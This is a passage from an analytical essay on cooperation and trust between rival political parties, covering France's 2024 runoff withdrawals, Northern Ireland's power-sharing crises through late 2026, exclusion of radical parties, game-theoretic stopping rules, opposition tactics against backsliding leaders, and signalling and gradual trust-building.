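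In June 2024 Macron called an early parliamentary election. Marine Le Pen's National Rally and its allies led the first round with about a third of the vote. The New Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties, won 28 percent, and Macron's centrist coalition, Ensemble, won 20. If no candidate wins a district outright, those with votes from at least 12.5 percent of registered voters can go through to a second round. Verfassungsblog's *France's Legislative Elections and the Uncertain Path to 2027* explains that high turnout made this threshold easier to reach, so three candidates qualified in 306 districts, up from eight in 2022. If the left and the centre had split the vote in those districts, the National Rally could have won many of them with less than half the vote.

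Taiclet's *Parliamentary election in France, June-July 2024* (2025) reports that 210 candidates then withdrew, which left only 89 three-way contests.

| | Candidates who withdrew | Withdrawals in its favour | Runoffs against the National Rally it won after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Popular Front | 125 | 79 | 51 of 79 |
| Ensemble | 80 | 93 | 85 of 93 |
| The Republicans (conservative) | 3 | 29 | – |

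The National Rally won 93 of its 353 two-way contests, and 154 of its candidates who had led in the first round lost. It finished third with 125 seats, plus 17 for its allies, behind the New Popular Front with 178 and Ensemble with 150. If the National Rally had also won those 154 districts, it and its allies would have had about 296 seats, just above the 289 needed for a majority. That is an upper limit on the front's effect, because some of those candidates would have lost anyway.

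This cooperation avoided most of the problems of trust. A third-placed candidate gave up little by withdrawing, and nobody could reverse a withdrawal after the deadline. Each withdrawal also helped in its own district, whatever the other side did elsewhere. The left gave more than it received, so it would have refused if it had cared only about its lead over the other side.

Party leaders could withdraw their candidates but couldn't make their voters support a rival. In runoffs against the National Rally, 53 percent of conservative voters supported candidates from Ensemble, but fewer than 30 percent supported left-wing candidates. Left-wing candidates did about 15 points worse on average if they belonged to France Unbowed, the radical party of Jean-Luc Mélenchon. Taiclet links this to centrist and right-wing leaders who had described that party as just as unacceptable as the National Rally.

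The left and the centre had agreed only on stopping the National Rally. Deloy's *The left-wing forces come out ahead in the French legislative elections* (2024) reports that, as the results came in, France Unbowed would govern only to carry out the left's own programme, including repeal of the 2023 pension reform, which had raised the retirement age to 64. Prominent centrists wanted a broad coalition without France Unbowed. Macron refused to appoint a prime minister from the left and chose a conservative whose party had 47 members in its parliamentary group. Taiclet notes that this government tried to survive with outside support from the National Rally. The party that the front had kept from power could therefore decide when the government fell, and the government fell within months. Reuters' *France passes delayed 2026 budget ending months long saga* (2026) reports that two prime ministers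 had lost their jobs over budget disputes since the election.

A narrower deal between Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu and the Socialists worked better. Lecornu survived two no-confidence votes in October 2025 because the Socialists abstained, and Bortoletto (2025) reports that they demanded changes to the 2026 budget in return. He made concessions on pensions, and in December the National Assembly passed the social security budget by 13 votes (Hallam, *France*, 2025). The last no-confidence motions failed in February, when the far left's won 260 of the 289 votes it needed and the far right's won 135 (Bloomberg, *France Adopts Budget After Premier Wins No-Confidence Votes*, 2026).

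The Socialists could enforce this deal themselves by bringing the government down at the next vote if Lecornu broke his word. But the deal damaged their alliance with France Unbowed. Brussels Signal's *French Socialist Party saves French government* (2026) quotes Mélenchon accusing the Socialists of "stealing 65 opposition votes" from the left and telling supporters to remember it at the municipal elections. A party that makes a deal with one rival may lose its deal with another, and its own supporters may also punish it for compromising.

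### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's rules give its main parties much less choice about cooperating than the French parties had. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, share a government called the Executive. The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers and come from different sides. If either resigns, the other loses office too. Parties receive ministries according to their number of seats in the Assembly at Stormont, so neither side has to fear that the other will shut it out. The design's weakness is that either side can stop the whole government.

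The Irish News' *Formation of the Northern Ireland Assembly* (2023) lists the main interruptions:

| Period | Cause |
|---|---|
| February–May 2000 | London suspended the institutions because the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had not agreed a timetable for giving up its weapons |
| August and September 2001 | London suspended them twice, briefly, during the same dispute |
| October 2002–May 2007 | Allegations that the IRA was running a spy ring at Stormont |
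| January 2017–January 2020 | Martin McGuinness of the nationalist party Sinn Féin resigned in a dispute over a renewable energy scheme |
| February 2022–February 2024 | Paul Givan of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) resigned over post-Brexit trade rules |

The newspaper estimates that the Assembly has been out of action for more than 40 percent of the time it could have operated. In the five years to November 2022, the Executive was inactive 59 percent of the time.

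Delivery in stages failed in the dispute over weapons because unionists and republicans could not agree on who should move first. It worked better in 2024, when the DUP ended its boycott. The party's leader, Jeffrey Donaldson, said it would return once the British government had put into effect the measures it had promised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Northern Ireland*, the deal was meant to ease trade with the rest of the United Kingdom and reassure unionists about Northern Ireland's place in it.

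London, not Sinn Féin, made those concessions. When an outside government offers concessions to restore cooperation, it can make walking out more attractive. If a party loses 2 points by boycotting, and London might end the boycott with an offer worth 5, the party gains on average whenever the chance of such an offer is above 40 percent. London's alternative is to suspend the institutions and govern directly, but this has become harder. The Institute for Government's *Direct rule in Northern Ireland* explains that it would now require a new act of Parliament.

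In 2026 the Executive survived a serious quarrel that began with the government's ban on a parade at Drumcree by the Orange Order, a Protestant organisation. First Minister Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin joined protests on the Garvaghy Road, and some DUP politicians wanted their deputy First Minister, Emma Little-Pengelly, to force O'Neill out by resigning. The DUP's leader, Gavin Robinson, chose a smaller penalty. *Weekly Bulletin 31/10/26* (2026), from the Northern Irish politics website Slugger O'Toole, reports that he ended joint engagements and stopped O'Neill from attending an economic summit with the prime minister, but said the party would not collapse the Executive.

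The DUP held back more because of voters than out of goodwill. *Collapsing Stormont* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes an analysis by the journalist Freya McClements, who found that the party did not want to be blamed for a collapse shortly before an Assembly election. But a more hardline unionist party was close behind it, and a poll reported in Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 21/11/26* (2026) found that 49 percent of unionists wanted Little-Pengelly to resign to remove O'Neill, while 43 percent did not. The penalty did no visible harm to Sinn Féin, whose support made the biggest jump the pollster had ever recorded for a single party, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026). The poll can't separate the effect of the DUP's response from that of the parade dispute.

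An Executive can stay in office without accomplishing much. In November the DUP used a petition of concern against Sinn Féin's bill on Irish-language education. The petition lets 30 of the 90 Assembly members require a measure to win support from both communities. The budget was the more serious problem. In September the UK government had offered £1.25 billion of general funding over three years, plus smaller sums for public services, housing and tackling benefit fraud, according to 4ni's *UK Government Puts Forward Over £1.5bn Package For Northern Ireland Executive* (2026). Northern Ireland Secretary Chris Bryant called the offer "full and final", while the Sinn Féin finance minister asked for £1.5 billion for the current year alone.

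On 5 December 2026 there was still no budget. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 05/12/26* (2026) reports that departments could spend at most 95 percent of the previous year's funding, and that the DUP's leader had warned that departments could run out of money in January. O'Neill and Little-Pengelly had each met the prime minister two days earlier and then held joint talks with Bryant. That week the Assembly passed a permanent ban on fracking and a bill on flood management.

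The rivals can therefore still pass laws that neither badly wants to stop. They find it harder to divide a limited budget, and each may prefer to let London impose the unpopular decisions, which Bryant said he was "very, very close" to doing. The Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland’s “government in name only” is failing to deliver* argues that the dominant parties don't seem to face consequences for poor results. If so, the rules protect each side from the other but give neither much reason to make the partnership work.

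### Whether to exclude radical parties

Mainstream parties can form a common front to exclude a radical party, or they can govern with it. Supporters of inclusion argue that holding office forces a party to compromise and exposes its failures. Opponents answer that a party hostile to democratic rules could use office to change them, as the Nazis did.

Studies conflict on whether working with an extreme party makes it more moderate. In *The Party as Pariah* (2007), Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug found that western European anti-immigration parties tended to stay extreme if other parties shut them out, and to moderate if other parties dealt with them. But Tjitske Akkerman and Matthijs Rooduijn, in *Pariahs or Partners?* (2015), found that radical right parties did not generally become more moderate when others stopped treating them as outcasts. Cause and effect are hard to separate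 because other parties are more likely to exclude a party that is already extreme.

Recent elections don't show that either approach reliably shrinks these parties:

| Country | What other parties did | What happened at the polls |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Governed with Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom in 2024–25 | It fell from 37 seats to 26 in October 2025 |
| Austria | Conservatives governed with the Freedom Party in 2017–19 | It fell from 26 to 16 percent in 2019, then came first with 29 percent in 2024 |
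| Germany | Excluded Alternative for Germany | It rose from about 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in February 2025 |
| Portugal | Kept Chega out of national government | It became the second-largest party in parliament in May 2025, but its leader lost the presidential runoff of February 2026 by about two to one |

In the Dutch election, two smaller radical right parties gained almost exactly what Wilders lost, so the three together went from 41 seats to 42. The result therefore supports inclusion less than it seems to, even though Deloy reports that the centre-left liberals of D66 emerged as the strongest party. The Austrian party's losses in 2019 followed a corruption scandal and did not last. Germany's exclusion of its radical right coincided with a weak economy and public anger about immigration, which could have helped that party under either policy.

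Portugal's runoff resembled the French one, since many conservatives backed the Socialist candidate even though the governing centre-right party endorsed nobody. In the Czech Republic, five parties formed a front that also governed, taking office together in 2021 and replacing the populist prime minister Andrej Babiš. One of them left the coalition in 2024, and Babiš's party won the October 2025 election by what Deloy calls a landslide.

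Exclusion reliably keeps a party out of ministries while it lasts, which matters most if the harm the party could do there would be hard to reverse. But exclusion gets harder as the party grows. If it has 10 percent of the seats, the other parties need 56 percent of the remaining seats for a majority, and if it has 35 percent, they need 77 percent. In France, leaving out the National Rally and its allies meant that a majority required two thirds of the other deputies. Leaving out France Unbowed as well, as leading centrists wanted, raised that to about four fifths. At that point almost every remaining party can block a government, and the one that fears the excluded parties least can demand the most for joining.

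## When to stop cooperating and how to start again

If party B breaks its word, party A's harshest response is to exclude it. A also has milder options, which differ in how much A can still learn about B afterwards.

| Response | When it suits | What A can still learn about B | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the defection | It was minor, or may have been a mistake | Whether B defects again while A cooperates | B concludes that defecting is cheap |
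| Impose a limited penalty, then return to cooperation | It was deliberate, but B probably still wants the truce | Whether B returns when the penalty ends | B takes the penalty for a new attack |
| Suspend cooperation on one issue | B's other deals with A are holding | How B behaves on the other issues | The dispute spreads |
| End cooperation | B is probably hostile, or one more betrayal would be ruinous | Almost nothing, since friendly and hostile rivals both defect once A does | A loses a truce that B wanted |

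Northern Ireland's DUP chose something close to the third option in 2026, when it ended joint engagements with the First Minister but stayed in the Executive. A can lose much less by suspending cooperation on one issue than by ending it altogether. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9, A loses 2 points a round, or 20 in all, if permanent conflict replaces a permanent truce. If the truce covers five equally important issues, A loses only 4 by suspending cooperation on one of them.

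### A stopping rule

Suppose A starts out 90 percent confident that B is a conditional cooperator, which is odds of 9 to 1. A conditional cooperator still appears to defect in 10 percent of rounds, because of accidents, misreadings or members who act on their own. A hostile party appears to defect in 80 percent. Since a hostile party is eight times as likely to appear to defect, each apparent defection divides A's odds by eight.

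| Apparent defections in a row | Odds that B is a conditional cooperator | A's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| 2 | 9 to 64 | 12% |
| 3 | 9 to 512 | 2% |

A should stop cooperating when its confidence that B is friendly falls below its threshold belief. In the earlier example of a long relationship in which one betrayal does little harm, the threshold was 6 percent, so A stops after the third defection. In the example where one betrayal lost A 21 points, the threshold was 57 percent, so A stops after the first defection, even though B is still slightly more likely to be friendly than hostile.

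A can regain confidence in B after a defection. A conditional cooperator is 4.5 times as likely as a hostile party to be seen cooperating, so if B defects once and then cooperates, A's confidence that B is a conditional cooperator recovers to 84 percent. Some defections are stronger evidence of hostility than others. If a conditional cooperator is half as likely as a hostile party to redraw a map under a court order, seeing B do so lowers A's confidence only from 90 to 82 percent. A single act that is forty times as likely to come from a hostile party lowers it from 90 to 18 percent.

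The rule is approximate because its thresholds come from a game without noise. Suppose a friendly B defects by accident in a tenth of rounds, so that A averages 2.7 points a round from the truce instead of 3. Suppose also that A can stop at any time, and that a friendly B never cooperates again once A has stopped. The 6 percent threshold then rises to about 12 percent. That is almost exactly A's confidence after two defections, so A could reasonably stop after the second defection or wait for a third.

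Noise affects the 57 percent threshold more. If A loses 20 points in every accident, then even if B certainly wants the truce, A averages only 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7 points a round, less than the 1 point it gets from open conflict. With so much at stake, a truce makes sense only if most apparent defections are harmless misreadings, or if a court or other safeguard limits the damage.

### Losses that cannot be reversed

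Suppose B takes control of the electoral commission, and A loses 2 points in every later round as a result. With a δ of 0.9, the loss adds up to 20 points, so a single defection can do enough damage to justify ending cooperation.

A captured institution also weakens A's response to the next defection. Waiting for a third defection is safe only if A will still be able to retaliate afterward. If B's second defection is to fill the constitutional court with loyalists, A may no longer be able to win a lawsuit or a fair election. B then has less to fear from open conflict and may prefer it to a truce.

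In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in the 2021 legislative election. The new legislature removed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber on its first day, so an opposition that waited for a second warning before it stopped cooperating would already have lost the court. Four months later the replacement judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

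But stopping early also means acting on false alarms. If a friendly party appears to defect in 10 percent of rounds, an opponent that always stops at the first apparent defection has a 52 percent chance of ending a good truce within seven rounds. A can reduce this risk by applying the strict rule only to courts, electoral commissions and other things it could not get back, and by being more patient about budgets and ordinary laws.

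### When the opposition can't tell what the government intends

Opposition parties face this problem when an elected leader starts to weaken the checks on his own power. Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, give the example of a president who bypasses the legislature by decree. If the opposition treats the decree as a one-off when it is the first step in a takeover, it will later regret not resisting. If it treats a one-off as the start of a takeover, it wastes resources and may provoke the takeover it feared. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this "regime uncertainty" and argues that it divides the defenders of democracy, separates them from the wider public and can discourage people from voting.

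Cleary and Öztürk distinguish moderate from radical responses. A moderate opposition tries to block a particular measure and waits for the next election. A radical one tries to remove the leader before then, for example by calling for a coup, boycotting an election to create a crisis or asking a court to ban the ruling party. They build on the political scientist Laura Gamboa's comparison of Venezuela and Colombia in *Opposition at the Margins* (2017). Gamboa argues that tactics outside the institutions are most harmful when their aim is to oust the president. Such tactics make the opposition lose legitimacy at home and abroad, and give the president an excuse for repression.

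The two works cover six presidencies and premierships:

| Leader | Opposition's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Chávez, Venezuela | Moderate at first, radical from 2002 | The leader took over |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | Moderate until 2007, radical in 2008–10 and 2015–16 | The leader took over |
| Thaksin Shinawatra, Thailand | Moderate until 2005, radical in 2006 | The army removed him |
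| Evo Morales, Bolivia | Mostly moderate until 2018, radical in 2019 | He resigned after the army suggested it |
| Rafael Correa, Ecuador | Moderate throughout | He left office in 2017 |
| Álvaro Uribe, Colombia | Mainly through congress and the courts | He left office in 2010 |

In Turkey, secular leaders had long distrusted Erdoğan, who once compared democracy to a streetcar that you leave when you reach your stop. In December 2003 the country's top generals met to discuss the threat they saw in him, but could not agree on what to do. Twenty days later they invited him to a briefing and asked him what he had meant by the streetcar remark.

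After Erdoğan's party won again in 2007, the chief prosecutor asked the constitutional court to ban it, and the court narrowly refused. In 2010 the party won a referendum on changes that gave it more control over the judiciary. Many liberals supported the changes because they thought the prosecutor and judges had overstepped. In 2016 a group of officers attempted a coup. Erdoğan's approval rose to 68 percent, the state expelled about 100,000 public employees, and voters narrowly approved a powerful presidency the next year. The opposition parties suffered even though they had opposed the coup, so a moderate party may be harmed by what its more radical allies do.

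Venezuela's opposition had more power at first than it did later. It supported a failed coup in 2002 and a long oil strike soon afterwards, and it boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left Chávez's allies with every seat. Colombia's opposition kept using congress and the courts, and in 2010 the constitutional court stopped President Uribe from seeking a third term. Gamboa points out that popularity doesn't explain the difference, because Uribe was very popular throughout, while from 2001 to 2003 Chávez was not.

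In Ecuador, Jaime Nebot, the mayor of Guayaquil, led large protests against Correa's policies in 2015. When some of the crowd chanted for Correa to go, Nebot told them they would have to vote him out. Correa did not run in 2017, and his successor restored term limits.

These comparisons have a serious selection problem, because oppositions do not choose their tactics at random. Cleary and Öztürk themselves expect radical tactics after repeated election defeats, when the leader is already strong. Suppose half of all such leaders are determined autocrats, who succeed 80 percent of the time, and the other half succeed 20 percent. Suppose determined autocrats provoke radical opposition in 70 percent of cases and the others in 30 percent. Leaders who face radical opposition will then succeed 62 percent of the time and the rest 38 percent, even if tactics make no difference.

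The detailed histories are somewhat useful because they show how a radical move helped a leader win support, as in Turkey's 2010 referendum. But Cleary and Öztürk accept that Erdoğan's party might have moved against the courts anyway. They also count Ecuador as a success even though they liken its system under Correa to competitive authoritarianism, in which elections are real but unfair. They thought Bolivia was unlikely to return to democratic institutions in late 2020, but the delayed election took place that October and Morales's party won.

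Moderation is not always enough. Gamboa argues in *How Oppositions Fight Back* that it depends on strong support for democracy at home and abroad, and cites El Salvador, where democracy eroded quickly without that support. *A Long Battle* (2025) finds that Turkey's opposition has relied mainly on elections without achieving a lasting recovery. In the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela’s democratic collapse*, Gamboa says the 2024 election showed that an opposition can win a vote under a highly authoritarian government, but that winning does not guarantee a change of power. She thinks combining institutional and non-institutional tactics would probably be stronger.

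Timing makes the choice harder. Gamboa's main warning is the title of her ECPS interview, *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It's Usually Too Late*. This is a reason to stop cooperating early, but not necessarily to turn radical. A party can refuse to share power with a leader, vote against his bills and challenge him in court without trying to remove him before the next election.

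### Whether defenders of democracy may break its norms

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked whether a just society has to tolerate a group that would take away other people's liberties if it could. He thought that such a group has no right to complain if others restrict it, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. But he thought others may restrict it only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that it threatens their own security and free institutions.

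Rawls expected many intolerant groups to grow loyal to a just constitution after living under its protection. This would fail if a group was strong enough to impose its will immediately, or grew too fast for its members to change. His condition for restricting a group's liberty, such as by banning a party, depends on both evidence and stakes, like the stopping rule, so dislike of the group isn't enough. A can refuse to form a coalition with B without meeting this condition, because B has no right to A's partnership.

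In *Ethics and Affect in Resistance to Democratic Regressions*, Wolkenstein (2023) considers what citizens may do once an elected government has damaged democracy, whereas Rawls was considering an intolerant minority in a just society. Wolkenstein rejects "democratic purism", the belief that citizens must always use democratic means. He argues that if the government has closed off every democratic way of removing it, purists could spend the rest of their lives under it.

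Wolkenstein proposes a principle of "democracy-restoring reciprocity", under which citizens may break democratic norms in rough proportion to the government's own violations, but only if this promises to help restore democracy. He adapts the idea from the political scientist Andreas Schedler, who allows limited violations to protect democratic institutions that still work. Wolkenstein's version permits more, because it applies where such institutions have already broken down. In extreme cases it could permit an opposition to destroy ballot boxes to prevent official fraud, or even commit fraud of its own. It doesn't permit retaliation for its own sake, or acts likely to provoke a violent crackdown.

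The evidence from Turkey and Venezuela makes the second condition hard to meet. If breaking norms usually strengthens the government, it is seldom likely to restore democracy, so the principle rarely permits it. Wolkenstein admits that breaking them can discredit the opposition and have unpredictable results, but thinks that accepting rules designed to keep a government in power may sometimes be worse.

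People can also misjudge whether democratic means have run out. Wolkenstein's main example is Hungary, where the ruling party won 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and then rewrote the electoral rules. He also mentions sustained attacks on the courts and press in Poland. His article appeared in 2023. That October, Polish opposition parties won a majority in an ordinary election, and took office two months later. Poland's government had captured less of the state than Hungary's, but an angry citizen could easily have missed the difference.

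Partisans are especially likely to make this mistake because, as Braley and colleagues found, they overestimate how readily their opponents would break democratic norms. If each side broke norms in proportion to what it believed about the other, both could go much further than the facts justified while sincerely claiming to restore democracy. Wolkenstein hopes that brief periods of despair will make citizens examine the evidence more soberly. An independent record of what each side has done would probably be more reliable than despair.

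### Announced concessions

After cooperation ends, neither side learns much by waiting, so one of them has to do something different. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States to do this with the Soviet Union. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

Under Osgood's plan, A announces a small concession, explains that it is meant to reduce tension, and invites B to respond in kind. A then makes the concession on the promised date, whatever B says. A keeps making small concessions for a while even if B does not respond, and makes larger ones if B does. A keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, and imposes a limited penalty if B tries to exploit it.

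The announcement makes the concession harder to misread, and the series gives B time to respond. A can also lose little if the series fails. Suppose A makes five concessions in a row, each on a matter a tenth as important as the main dispute. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9, A loses about 0.4 points if B ignores them all, but gains about 11.8 points if B responds to the fifth with a lasting truce. The series is therefore worth trying if A sees at least a 3.5 percent chance of success. A party that stopped after three defections is only 2 percent confident, so it would need some new reason for hope, such as a change in B's leadership.

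The best-known example is President John F. Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The case fits Osgood's plan, but the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had already given both sides a strong reason to reduce tension.

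### Signals a hostile party would not send

Small concessions may start a conversation, but a hostile party can make them too without losing much. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled how a state that wants to cooperate can prove it. Its signal has to involve a sacrifice large enough that a hostile state would not make it, but not so large that a friendly state would refuse to make it too.

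We can use the standard payoffs to calculate how large such a signal has to be. Suppose A will resume cooperation if B makes a large enough concession. If B is hostile, it will then exploit A once and go back to conflict, gaining T − P, or 4 points. If B wants a truce, it will gain R − P, or 2 points, in every round, which is worth 20 points in all if δ is 0.9. A concession that loses B between 4 and 20 points is therefore worth making only if B means to keep the truce.

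The range exists only if

(R − P)/(1 − δ) > T − P, which is the same as δ > (T − R)/(T − P).

This condition is almost the same as the one for grim trigger. If B does not expect the relationship to last long enough to sustain a truce, B cannot prove that it wants one by making a concession. At a δ of 0.6, the range is only from 4 to 5 points, so B would have to judge very precisely how much to give up.

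Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe. A Soviet Union planning to attack would have been reluctant to give those up. In party politics, too, the best signals are concessions that hurt a hostile party more than a friendly one. For example, a party that planned to gerrymander would lose far more by letting an independent commission draw electoral maps than a party that didn't. The Democrats' offer to stop redrawing maps if Republicans do proves little, because they give up nothing until Republicans accept.

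Criticism from a leader's own side can make her signal more believable. If B's leader angers her primary voters by making a concession, A has more reason to think she means it. But she may lose the leadership because of that anger before A responds.

### Starting small

A and B can also test each other by cooperating on minor matters first and gradually raising the stakes. In two papers (1999 and 2002), the economist Joel Watson studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas whose stakes change over time and identified circumstances in which rising stakes play a key part in sustaining cooperation.

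The stakes must rise slowly enough that a hostile opponent would rather betray early than wait. Suppose B gains nothing from the truce but can betray A once for a profit proportional to the stakes. If the stakes grow by a factor g each round, waiting another round multiplies that profit by g but discounts it by δ. B will therefore betray A early, while little is at stake, only if g is below 1/δ. If δ is 0.9, the stakes can grow by at most about 11 percent a round, so raising them from a tenth of their full level to the full level takes at least about 22 rounds. If they grow faster, B does better to behave well until the stakes are high, so A can't tell from B's good record whether B is hostile.

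*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) tested the approach in its shortest form, a game of two rounds. At the University of Wisconsin, 110 students each played 20 games, with a new partner every time. In each round, players could take some points for themselves or give their partner three times as many. The total at stake in each game was always the same, but the researchers varied how much of it came in the second round.

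| Share of the stakes in round 2 | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 | Points earned by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

In the two-round game, pairs earned most when somewhat more was at stake in the second round than in the first. When nearly everything was at stake in the second round, most people cooperated in the first round but few did in the second. Among games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round 232 times, but both cooperated again in only 26 of those games. Starting small therefore raised total earnings, but cooperation when little was at stake was a poor guide to cooperation when a lot was. The players knew that the second round was the last, which gave them more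 reason to defect than people who expect to keep dealing with each other would have.

In a follow-up, *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let players propose how to split the stakes between rounds, and the computer picked one partner's proposal at random. The share of players who tended to put more of the stakes in the second round rose from 36 percent in the first six games to 54 percent in the last six of the 20 games. In a longer session of 40 games, it rose from 45 to 64 percent. The most profitable split was about the same as before.

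In the last ten games, pairs who chose their own splits earned about 10 percent more than pairs whose splits the computer had set. Where the split was fairly even, with 40 to 60 percent of the stakes in the second round, they earned about 19 percent more. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players read a partner's proposal as a sign of the partner's intentions. In the last ten games, players were more likely to cooperate if they could tell that their partner had also proposed a fairly even split, but over all 20 games that effect was close to zero.

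The new sessions with 20 games involved only 44 students, who had no history of conflict and no voters to answer to. Still, a party negotiating an end to a feud can look at how its rival wants to stage the deal. If B asks A to deliver nearly everything in the first stage and delays its own concessions until the last, A learns something about B before either side has conceded anything.
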